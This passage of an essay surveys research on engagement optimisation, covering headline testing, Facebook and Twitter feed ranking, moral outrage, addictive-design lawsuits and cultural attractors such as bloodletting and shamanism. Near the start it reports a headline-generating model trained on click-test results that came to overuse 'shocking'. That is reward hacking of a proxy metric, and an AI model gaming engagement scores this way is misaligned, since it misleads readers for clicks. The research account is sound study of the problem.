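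Rewarding quality and variety as well raised the quality score to 0.94 but lowered the predicted conversion rate to 0.20%, erasing about three-quarters of the earlier gain. This looks like the trade-off between merit and appeal in the small model at the start. However, a program predicted these conversion rates, and Lee's results suggest that some of the lost gain may never have been real. In a live test, the system with all the rewards raised actual conversions by 9.19% compared with Baidu's older model.

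In *From What Works to Why It Works*, the Yale researchers Tong Wang and K. Sudhir report that training a model in the standard way on the results of Upworthy's headline tests increased the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Readers would learn to ignore the word if a publisher used it that often, but the tests couldn't detect this because each one compared headlines for a single story.

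To fix this, they gave the model some tested explanations of why headlines attract readers, such as a gap in the reader's knowledge or a detail relevant to the audience. This reduced clickbait and exaggeration, even though the training didn't directly penalize either. Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time and those from standard training 31.5%. This result is encouraging, but it reflects what people say they prefer, and Facebook's survey suggests they may click on something else.

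## Feeds ranked by engagement and the spread of moral outrage

Upworthy's editors chose between several headlines for one story, while a social media company may have to choose between hundreds of posts for the top of one user's screen. Early feeds showed the newest post first, but most large platforms now rank posts by engagement. A program predicts how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or linger over each post, and the posts with the highest predicted engagement go to the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of reaction in April 2023.

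Ranking a feed by engagement searches through posts that users write. It affects readers, who see the top-ranked posts, and writers, who can see which of their posts did well and write the next one accordingly.

### Facebook's point system

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less. The company responded early in 2018 with a new measure, meaningful social interactions, which gave points to each kind of user interaction. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, CNN's Rachel Metz reported the weights from an internal note.

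| Response to a post | Points, first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe the same system in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, but they value a reply to an invitation at either 5 or 30 points.

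To rank posts by such a measure, a program multiplies each weight by the chance that the user will respond in that way, and adds up the results:

score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(emoji reaction) + 30 × P(significant comment)

where P is the predicted probability. The real ranking was more complicated and Facebook kept changing it, but this short version is enough to show what the weights do. The table applies it to two posts with invented probabilities. Post A might be a photo of a friend's new kitchen, and post B a story about a politician insulting somebody.

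| | Like | Angry reaction | Comment | Score | Score if anger earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 2% | 0.79 | 0.64 |

If 1,000 people saw each post, A would get 105 responses and B 90, but B would score more than three times as high. Facebook later reduced the weight of the angry reaction from 5 to 1.5, and planned to cut it to zero around October 2020. Even with that weight at zero, B would still score far higher than A, because most of its score comes from comments.

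Comments are a reasonable cue among friends, since people tend to comment when a post means something to them, but they also comment when a post annoys them. In 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook about the success of its list "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments were from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments were long enough to count, they would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes at the full rate, or 144,000 at the rate for strangers.

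Facebook chose the weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and learned that they cared more about who responded than about how. It also used experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback got people to post again. This helped a company that was short of posts, but it was a poor measure of whether a post was worth reading.

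The change worked by some of Facebook's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But in a company survey in the summer of 2018, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

Data scientists at Facebook later traced part of the trouble to a ranking bonus for posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. In tests, reducing this bonus for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, didn't want to extend the change to other posts if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. Facebook had introduced that metric as a way to improve users' well-being, but it became a reason to reject a change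 that might have improved their well-being.

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company had a team working to limit the damage. In 2021 Facebook said it would expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

### What Twitter's ranking added

Facebook's memos describe problems that employees noticed, but they don't show what the same users would have seen without the ranking. Milli and colleagues studied this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking program would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The comparison matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets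 under any system.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was larger, at 0.75 standard deviations. Hostility towards the other political side was 0.24 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed, so on the same assumption the ranked tweet would be more hostile about 57% of the time.

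Angry words had no clear effect on clicks at Upworthy. But clicks are private, and Twitter's ranking also counts public responses such as replies and retweets.

After reading a political tweet from the ranked feed, people felt worse about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations and slightly better about their own side, at least for the moment.

Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So, at least for political tweets, the ranking increased use without giving people more of what they said they wanted.

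One possible remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this. They took the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated and kept the ten the user most wanted to see more of. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's. However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents.

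People's stated wishes therefore seem to be a better measure of merit than their clicks and replies, but far from a perfect one, because people may sincerely want to read that their opponents are terrible. A modified feed, which broke ties between equally welcome tweets in favor of those without hostility to the other side, greatly reduced hostile content without adding more tweets from the reader's own side. All of these simulated feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that people would have liked to read.

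### Why the most active users count for more

A ranking program can favour extreme posts even if most people don't prefer them, because some users respond much more often than others. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small model of this process and tested it on people. It repeats four steps:

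1. A user sees a ranked list of ten news items about one event, from outlets that range from far left to far right, and clicks on one.
2. The user may then like or share the item.
3. The click adds 1 point to the item's popularity, and a like or share adds a further bonus.
4. The next user sees the items in order of popularity.

To set the model's parameters, the researchers observed 432 people using lists in random order. People clicked more on items from their own side and on items near the top. Each place up the list made a click about 9% more likely, so the first item had a little over twice the chance of the tenth. People on the far left liked or shared about 50% of the items they clicked on, and those on the far right about 47%, compared with between 30% and 40% for everyone else.

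These differences are modest, but a large bonus gives extra influence to users who like or share more often. If the bonus is 100 points, a click by someone on the far left, who likes or shares 50% of the time, adds an average of 1 + 0.50 × 100 = 51 points. A click by someone who likes or shares 35% of the time adds an average of 36. The far-left user has about 1.4 times as much influence on what the next person sees, whereas without the bonus both clicks would count the same. As extreme items move up the ranking, less extreme users also click on them more often, simply because the items are near the top.

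The model also allows for personalized rankings. With full personalization, left-leaning users see a ranking based only on the behaviour of other left-leaning users, and likewise for the centre and the right. Centrists and right-leaning users then no longer offset the far left's influence on the left's ranking.

D'Ignazi and colleagues tested the model on 1,534 people, whose clicks updated the lists that later participants saw. Some lists had neither the bonus nor personalization, and others had both at full strength. With both, far-right items rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2 on the lists shown to right-leaning users, and far-left items rose from 6.0 to 4.1 for left-leaning users. Clicks on extreme items from a user's own side increased by about 20% in both groups, and the extra clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist news. Centrist users' behaviour didn't change significantly.

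The experiment is good evidence that the loop can work as described. But the researchers changed the bonus and personalization at once, so the experiment can't show which did more, although their simulations suggest that personalization had the stronger effect. Participants also had to click on exactly one item per list, so they couldn't leave, as an irritated user of a real platform might. The researchers recorded what people clicked on but didn't measure what they came to believe.

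### Do moral words spread further?

Moral outrage is anger at something a person sees as wrong. The best-known evidence that it helps posts spread is *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017), which analysed more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that expressed both emotion and moral judgement, such as "shame", was associated with about 20% more retweets. The tweets spread mainly among people on the same political side.

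This is far more than the 2.3% that each negative word added to clicks on Upworthy's headlines. But Upworthy compared headlines for the same story, while Brady's team compared tweets that differed in many other ways. A tweet about a massacre is likely to contain more moral words than one about a committee meeting, and people might share it more however it was worded.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn made a sharper criticism in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021). They compared the explanation that moral words help tweets spread with a deliberately absurd one, that the letters X, Y and Z do. The moral explanation did no better. Moral language may still have an effect, but a correlation in a huge, messy collection of tweets is weak evidence for it, since researchers can find similar correlations for things that obviously don't matter.

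Brady and Van Bavel responded to doubts about the size of the effect with a preregistered replication and a meta-analysis of the available studies. They again found that posts with more moral-emotional words were shared more, though the average effect was smaller than in the 2017 study. The replication makes it less likely that the original correlation was a fluke, but it doesn't show that the words caused the sharing.

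Milli and colleagues describe the replications as mixed and argue that their audit helps because it accounts for whom people follow. The audit shows that Twitter's ranking favoured angry tweets, but it can't show whether people were responding to the anger itself or to the subject of the tweet.

### How writers learn outrage

Writers who see angry posts do well may write more of them. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. When users got more likes and retweets than usual for expressing outrage, they were more likely to express it again later. The effect was small. The model predicted about 2% to 3% more outrage the next day if a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual response. In two experiments on a simulated platform where the researchers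 controlled the likes, people also learned to choose outraged posts.

People responded to likes, but they also copied what was normal around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, users expressed a lot of it and their behaviour depended less on the likes they received. A community could therefore keep expressing outrage even if a platform stopped rewarding it, which would limit what a change in ranking can achieve.

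Professional writers probably learn faster, since it's their job to watch engagement numbers. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties said they tried not to rely on such attacks, but "you use what works" (quoted by Hagey and Horwitz).

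This is unusually direct testimony that a scoring system changed what people wrote, but it isn't neutral. A political party has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for its own nastiness, and BuzzFeed, which made a similar complaint, had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. A Facebook spokesman also pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

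Other internal research at Facebook did find a commercial incentive to provoke negative reactions. A memo from November 2018, which Metz describes, found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks on the link when they had more negative comments, as did posts linking to 13 other popular publishers. The memo's author compared the feed to fast food, whose long-term harm outweighs its short-term value.

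Readers may then overestimate how angry everyone else is. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues contacted people soon after they had tweeted about politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people who read the tweets judged the writers to be more outraged than the writers had reported. Seeing such tweets also led readers to believe that a whole network was angrier and more hostile than it was. If people adjust their tone to what seems normal, this mistake could produce more outrage even without a ranking program.

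Outrage can also carry false stories. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, studied about a million links on Facebook and tens of thousands of tweets. Links from unreliable sources drew more outrage than links from trustworthy ones. Outrage went with more sharing for both kinds of source. In the researchers' experiments, people were also more willing to share outrageous headlines without reading the article first. This suggests that angry readers are less likely to check a story, although some may share one to signal loyalty and not care much whether it's accurate. (Some false stories appeal to people even without a ranked feed.)

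### Changing how much hostility people see

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile posts affect readers, using a browser extension they built to rearrange people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter). A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. About one post in ten met that threshold.

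The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three ordinary days, some participants saw 91% fewer flagged posts than their control group, and others saw 23% more. Everyone rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party before and after, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party have typically taken about three years to change this much. In short surveys within the feed, anger fell by 5 points out of 100 when hostile posts were fewer and rose by 5 when they were more common. The effects on emotion had disappeared by the final survey.

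These results are fairly convincing because the researchers changed one kind of content and left the rest of the feed alone. But they are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warmer group and an equally wide one for the other. If feelings changed in proportion to the amount of hostile content, adding 23% should have had about a quarter of the effect of removing 91%, but the effect of adding was slightly larger than that of removing. Chance could explain this, but it might also matter that the extra posts agreed with the reader's own politics.

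The changes had no significant effect on how much people used X, or on how often they liked or reshared posts. A platform might be able to show less hostility without losing many users. But the reshare rate rose from 0.52% to 1.07% when people saw more hostile posts and fell from 0.74% to 0.46% when they saw fewer, so a bigger experiment might well show that reducing hostility lowers engagement.

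Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other kinds, but that flagged posts got no more than moderate political ones. This is hard to reconcile with the audit by Milli and colleagues, in which even the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose were more hostile than usual. Perhaps the likes and reshares of 1,256 people are too few to show the difference, or the algorithm was responding to something else, such as replies or time spent looking at posts.

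### Experiments that switched the ranking off

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their polarization and other political attitudes did not detectably change. Facebook's own staff had blamed reshared posts for much of the misinformation and hostility on the platform, but hiding those posts in a companion experiment reduced the political news people saw without detectably changing their beliefs.

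These large, careful experiments are evidence against the idea that a ranked feed keeps people angry and that the anger fades once the ranking is removed. They are weaker evidence about the effects of ranking over the years, because each participant got a chronological feed while everyone else on the platform still had a ranked one. The posts they saw came from people who had already learned what the ranking rewards, and changing one reader's feed can't undo that.

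The order in which people use ranked and chronological feeds may also matter. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran an experiment in the summer of 2023 with 4,965 American users of X. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for seven weeks, so they could study the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off.

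The next table compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Share Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Find investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Have a negative view of Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
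| Follow conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every difference in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. The comparison for switching off had about three times as many people as the other, so a small sample can't explain the lack of an effect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. X's ranking showed more posts by conservatives and by political activists, and 58% fewer from news organizations. People new to the ranked feed began to follow some of the activists. Someone who later returns to a chronological feed keeps seeing those accounts' posts because they still follow them. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one ended up with 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their *chronological* feeds than those who didn't switch.

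If this is right, the Meta experiments may have removed the ranking too late to detect its effect. But the people who started the study on X's chronological feed had earlier chosen to turn the ranking off. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, but they acknowledge that such people may also react differently for reasons nobody measured. X's owner may also have wanted different things from its ranking than Meta did.

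The study found no effect on polarization in either direction, which agrees with Meta's results. The ranking changed people's opinions on particular issues, but not how they felt about the two parties. Piccardi's team did change those feelings by directly increasing or reducing hostile posts. Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, including how much entertainment and news people see, and some of the effects may cancel out.

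All of this fits the weak reading of the comparison with ideas better than the strong one. Seven weeks of a ranked feed changed opinions by around five percentage points, which could decide a close election but left most people's views unchanged. The posts that scored best also had to compete with everything else in people's lives. However, nobody has tested the loop's effect on writers, which would require switching off the ranking for a whole country and seeing whether people's posts became calmer.

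### Trials over addictive design

Courts have focused more on how long platforms keep children watching than on political anger. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. She had used their platforms compulsively as a child and blamed them for her depression and anxiety. The jury awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, as KIOS reported in *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

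Her lawyers targeted the design of the platforms rather than the posts she had seen. They blamed features such as infinite scrolling, autoplaying videos and beauty filters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). Infinite scrolling and autoplay remove the points at which a person might put the phone down, much as a fast slot machine leaves little time between spins.

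The verdict matters mainly because many similar cases are pending. Duffy reported in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (2026) that the case was the first of more than 1,500 to reach trial, and that school districts and state attorneys general have brought hundreds more. The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators.

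Neither verdict is good evidence of how strongly these features affect the average user. The Los Angeles jury decided the case of one person, who had been badly affected. Meta argues that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. That argument didn't persuade the jury, though Bryce Martinez's complaint against the food companies failed because of a similar problem.

The judge refused Meta and YouTube's request to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta then appealed in July 2026, and YouTube did the same within days, as ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

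The European Union regulates design through its Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok and Meta in 2024, partly over features that might be addictive. One case concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people with points for watching videos and liking posts. It ended in August 2024, when TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards scheme from the EU. In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app broke the law through infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. TikTok rejected the finding.

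## Beliefs that spread because they appeal to the mind

Stories, remedies and religious beliefs changed and spread for thousands of years before anyone tested a headline or ranked a post, and nobody designed most of them. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber gave an influential account of how such ideas can still come to suit people's minds very well, whether or not they are true.

### How retelling reshapes an idea

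In *Explaining Culture* (1996), Sperber argued that people rarely copy an idea exactly. A listener takes in part of a story, forgets some of it, and later fills the gaps with whatever seems natural or interesting. The story stays recognizable because people's minds work in similar ways, so many of their changes go in the same direction, and the versions cluster around a form that people find gripping or easy to remember. Sperber called such a form a cultural attractor. One of his examples is the happy ending of *Little Red Riding Hood*, which listeners would tend to put back if someone told the story without it.

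Some simple arithmetic shows how careless retelling can still produce a stable tradition. Let x be a version's distance from the attractor, so that each retelling gives

new x = (1 − k) · x + error

where k is the strength of the pull. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Without any pull (k = 0), the versions after 100 retellings have a standard deviation of 10. If k is only 0.1, the errors never add up to a standard deviation of more than about 2.3, and a version that starts far from the attractor covers half the distance in about seven retellings.

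This process doesn't involve checking the story against the facts, so a memorable story can be an attractor whether it is true or false.

### Old abilities and new inputs

Sperber also distinguished between a mental ability's proper domain, the inputs it evolved to handle, and its actual domain, everything that now triggers it. For example, the ability to recognize faces presumably evolved for real human faces, but masks, portraits and cartoons trigger it too. Likewise, a songbird's response to eggs evolved for its own eggs, but Tinbergen's plaster egg also triggers it.

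The main difference is that people make these extra inputs themselves and pass them on. Portraits are a mild example. Olivier Morin found in 2013 that painters in Renaissance Europe increasingly showed their sitters looking straight at the viewer. A direct gaze is a strong cue that someone is paying attention, and although the cue is false in a portrait, few people would call the portrait a fraud.

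Beliefs can also enter an actual domain. Some researchers think people believe so readily in spirits because they are quick to suspect that somebody caused a noise or a misfortune. Our ancestors probably lost little by suspecting a prowler who wasn't there, but could lose a lot by missing a real one. This resembles Staddon's argument about birds that prefer giant eggs, because in both cases selection corrects only the harmful mistake. But it's a plausible story about the distant past, so it is open to Poe's objection to Barrett's book.

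### Changing a story and choosing one

Most theories of cultural evolution give a bigger role to selection, in which people choose among existing versions of an idea and copy the chosen one fairly faithfully. Selection can spread an idea quickly. If a slightly better-liked version starts as one copy in 1,000, and the ratio of its copies to all others rises by 10% in each round of copying, it makes up half of all copies after about 73 rounds. But selection can only spread a version that somebody has already come up with. Attraction produces the favoured version from other versions, and can produce it again after everyone has forgotten it.

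The versions already tend towards one form before anyone chooses between them, so attraction is not quite a search in the sense used so far. It also usually stops once the versions reach the attractor, whereas people who always choose the most shocking version can keep making a story more shocking.

The two processes usually work together and can be hard to separate. The preprint *The Varieties of Cultural Selection* classes attraction as a form of selection, while Lewens, in *Cultural selection*, combines the two in hybrid explanations. Experimenters can partly separate them with a transmission chain. The first person reads a story and writes it down from memory, the second person reads only that version and does the same, and so on. Nobody chooses between versions, so any consistent change must come from how people remember and rebuild the story.

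### Why so many cultures let blood

Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, used such chains to study bloodletting, which was one of the main treatments in Western medicine for centuries. They considered three explanations for its success: it worked, ancient physicians had given it prestige, or people found the idea attractive.

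They first searched a large database of anthropologists' reports and found that many unrelated cultures let blood, in different ways and for different complaints. Prestige alone can't explain this, because the fame of Greek physicians didn't reach all these places. Medical benefit can't explain it either, because people who had discovered a treatment that worked would tend to use it for the same illnesses.

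The researchers then ran three experiments in the United States, where doctors no longer bleed people as a general cure. In the first two, stories about bloodletting survived more retellings than stories about some other common treatments, and the kinds of bloodletting that survived best were also the most common around the world. The third began with a story about an accidental cut, which sometimes became a deliberate treatment as people retold it.

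This third result is the most striking, because the participants produced the idea of bloodletting without being given it. However, American participants had probably heard of bloodletting in history lessons, so they may have been rebuilding the story from something they already knew. Remembering a treatment is also a long way from letting a doctor try it on you. The experiments explain why the idea keeps coming back better than they explain why patients agreed to it. (Mercier, one of the authors, argues elsewhere that people are much less gullible than such examples suggest.)

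### Disgusting legends and talking trees

Urban legends are easier to study than medicine because researchers can rewrite them. In *Emotional Selection in Memes* (2001), Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg ran three studies of disgust:

- People rated a set of legends. They were more willing to pass on the more disgusting ones, even after the researchers allowed for how true the stories seemed.
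- The researchers wrote several versions of the same legend. In one, for instance, a man might notice a dead rat in his drink before tasting it, and in another he might swallow part of the rat. People preferred to pass on the most disgusting version.
- The researchers counted disgusting themes in legends on the internet. Those with more of them appeared on more websites.

The second study is the most convincing because it varied only the disgusting details, as Upworthy varied only the headline. But it measured what people said they would pass on, not what they actually passed on. In 2014, Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas found that disgusting versions had an advantage when people chose what to read, when they recalled it, and when they chose what to pass on. Disgust evidently helps a legend through both selection and attraction.

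The evidence is weaker for another proposed attractor, the slightly counterintuitive concept. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer suggested that people remember a thing especially well if it breaks one or two ordinary expectations but meets the rest. An example would be a tree that listens to conversations but is otherwise normal. If the tree also existed only on Tuesdays and remembered the future, it would be too hard to think about.

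In 2001 Justin Barrett and Melanie Nyhof found that counterintuitive concepts survived retelling better than ordinary or merely odd ones. Ara Norenzayan and colleagues reported in 2006 that the best-known of the Grimms' fairy tales mostly contained two or three counterintuitive elements, while the number in the forgotten tales varied more widely. But Lauren Gonce and colleagues found in the same year that people remembered ordinary concepts better when the concepts appeared in a list without a story. The advantage of counterintuitive concepts seems to depend on the context, and perhaps on how long people have to remember them.

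In *Cognitive attraction and online misinformation* (2019), Alberto Acerbi looked for several of these features in online misinformation. He coded 260 articles from websites known for hoaxes and fake news for threats, disgust, sex, gossip, celebrities, counterintuitive elements and other features. Most of the articles had at least some of them. He concluded that misinformation can be high-quality in the sense that it fits what people find interesting.

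Nguyen's restaurant comparison suggests that invented stories would have more of these features than true ones, but Acerbi didn't code a matching set of true articles, so his results can't show this. Real news often covers threats and celebrities too.

### Practices that seem to work

A good story only has to hold people's attention, but people adopt a cure or a tool because they want it to do something. In *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, the anthropologist Singh (2022) argues that people try out practices, judge how well they serve a goal, keep the ones that seem best and pass them on. He calls this subjective selection. Because people choose practices by how effective they seem, the same process can improve a spear or a ritual.

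Shamanism is his main example of a practice that seems to work but doesn't. A shaman enters an unusual state, such as a trance, to deal with spirits or other unseen beings, usually to heal people or find out hidden things. Clients want to control illness, weather and other dangerous, unpredictable events. They can't inspect a shaman's power over spirits, so they look for cues, and they find shamans more convincing when they seem unlike ordinary people. Shamans who compete for clients therefore have a reason to undergo frightening initiations, go without food or sex, and fall into dramatic trances.

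This is close to Yudkowsky's account of competing candy makers. It also predicts that seeing a shaman deny himself something will make people think he is more powerful. Singh and Joseph Henrich tested this with the Mentawai, who live on an island off Sumatra. Participants did infer that a self-denying shaman was different from other people and had supernatural powers. The experiment supports the proposed cue, though it doesn't show how many more clients self-denial would attract.

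Divination also benefits from chance, since some of its answers will be right. A diviner who guesses the sex of unborn babies will succeed about half the time. In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (2021), Ze Hong and Henrich argued that people also underreport failures. If people report every correct guess but only a third of the wrong ones, 75% of the guesses that listeners hear about will be correct. Listeners could weigh these reports sensibly and still trust the diviner too much.

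Existing beliefs also affect which methods seem likely to work. A method of making rain with lizards became popular in China during the Song dynasty because lizards look like dragons, which the Chinese had long associated with rain. People who didn't make that connection would have had little reason to try it.

### Super-attractors and their critics

Singh (2025), in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, applied the theory to traditions that appear almost everywhere, which he calls super-attractors. Each is a package of features that work together, and each develops in very different environments. His examples include shamanism, marriage, dance songs, lullabies, hero stories and systems of justice.

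Shamanism seems hard to get rid of. Singh cites a review that found it in 29 of 33 hunter-gatherer societies, and states and religious authorities have often tried to destroy it, with at most brief success. But super-attractors don't appear in all circumstances, as an instinct would. The Northern Aché of Paraguay, whose ancestors went through several population collapses, had neither dancing nor lullabies when anthropologists studied them. The Sirionó of Bolivia seem to have lost shamanism in a similar way.

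These traditions could also be so widespread because human groups inherited them from common ancestors. Singh replies that traditions change too fast to have stayed alike for so long unless something kept returning them to the same form. He also suggests that the Andaman Islanders may have lost much of their culture in a population collapse and then rebuilt it in isolation, but he admits this case is speculative.

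*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the article in July 2026. Several of the objections concern what the theory explains:

- Subjective selection could mean the choices of individuals or a process across a whole population, and one commentator complained that the article doesn't keep the two apart. The same commentator objected that "super-attractor" both names the pattern and suggests an explanation for it.
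- Others said that the mental processes behind culture need not be conscious or coherent, and that the theory relies too heavily on people's reasons for acting. Heintz and Nettle (2026), in *Language is a super-attractor*, made a related point. Speakers' goals explain many features of language, but others come from how people learn and perceive it, without anyone intending them.
- *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems* argues that people also learn their goals from each other, and that these goals change over time along with the practices that serve them.
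- Another commentator pointed to moral progress, such as the decline of cruel punishments, as something that a search for useful practices can't explain by itself.

The theory also risks circularity, because it can explain anything if every surviving practice must have seemed useful to somebody. Singh anticipated this in the original article. He argued that explaining a practice well requires naming the goal and saying why the practice seems to serve it, and he listed predictions that could fail. For example, people should use a practice more when it seems more effective, even if its real effect stays the same. Scarfe's experiment with slot machine sounds was a similar test.

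In a published reply, Singh noted that most of the commentators accepted the importance of goals and of how people evaluate practices. He attributed many of their objections to larger disagreements about how to study culture. This is reasonable, but the objection about learned goals seems especially important for ideas. A candy bar has to satisfy a taste that people already have, whereas an idea can succeed partly by changing the goals people judge it by. A religion, for example, can teach people to fear damnation and then offer them a way to avoid it.

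### Spears, cures and feedback from the world

Singh's theory uses the same process to explain spears, which work, and magic, which doesn't, so the difference between them must come from what people can see when a practice fails.

If a good spear kills a deer in 60% of throws and a bad one in 30%, a hunter who throws each 20 times will see more kills with the good one about 97% of the time. If he uses the bad spear because he prefers its look, he will soon have less to eat.

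Now suppose 80% of people with some fever recover if left alone, but only 75% if a doctor bleeds them. If the doctor bleeds 20 patients and leaves 20 alone, at least as many of the bled patients will recover about 42% of the time. To be as sure as the hunter, he would need roughly 500 patients in each group. But he probably wouldn't leave anybody untreated, so he would see three recoveries for every death and conclude that bloodletting works.

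A remedy that cut recovery from 80% to 50% would be about as easy to detect as the bad spear, at least for a doctor who compared patients who took it with patients who didn't. Appeal can therefore keep a harmful practice going only if the harm is small enough to miss. A similar limit applies to a cuckoo chick's begging.

Repeated experience helps only with some mistakes. After n trials, a practice's apparent merit is roughly

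apparent merit = M + A + luck/√n

where M is its merit and A is its appeal, as in the small model at the start. More trials make the luck term smaller, but they leave A alone. If a dramatic ceremony makes every recovery look more impressive, or people keep forgetting the failures, a thousand patients will mislead them as much as twenty. They need a score that doesn't depend on their impressions, such as a count of who died.

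The Paris physician Pierre Louis made such a count in the early nineteenth century. Among 77 patients with pneumonia, 44% of those bled in the first four days died, compared with 25% of those bled later. His numbers were too small to settle the matter, the patients bled early may have been sicker, and he had no group that went without bleeding. Still, supporters of early bleeding would hardly have expected this result, and the patients' doctors could easily have missed it.

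Poor feedback can also hide a practice's benefits. Handwashing and boiling water save lives, but people who do them still sometimes fall ill, and those who don't are often fine for weeks. Singh uses this to explain why such habits often fail to spread. The abstract *Talk by Helena Miton* contrasts bloodletting, which is dangerous but became popular, with vaccination, which works but meets resistance. When vaccination succeeds, parents can't see the illness their child would otherwise have had.

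Even good feedback doesn't help if people ignore it. Baseball produces a huge amount of data, yet managers long judged players partly by how fast they ran and neglected their ability to leave bad pitches alone. Feedback also improves a practice only with respect to the goal people are checking. In northern Somalia, groups of up to several thousand people shared the cost of compensating a victim's family after a killing. The payments were good at ending the immediate hostility, a result everyone could see, but they often did little to discourage the next killing because each member's share could be tiny.

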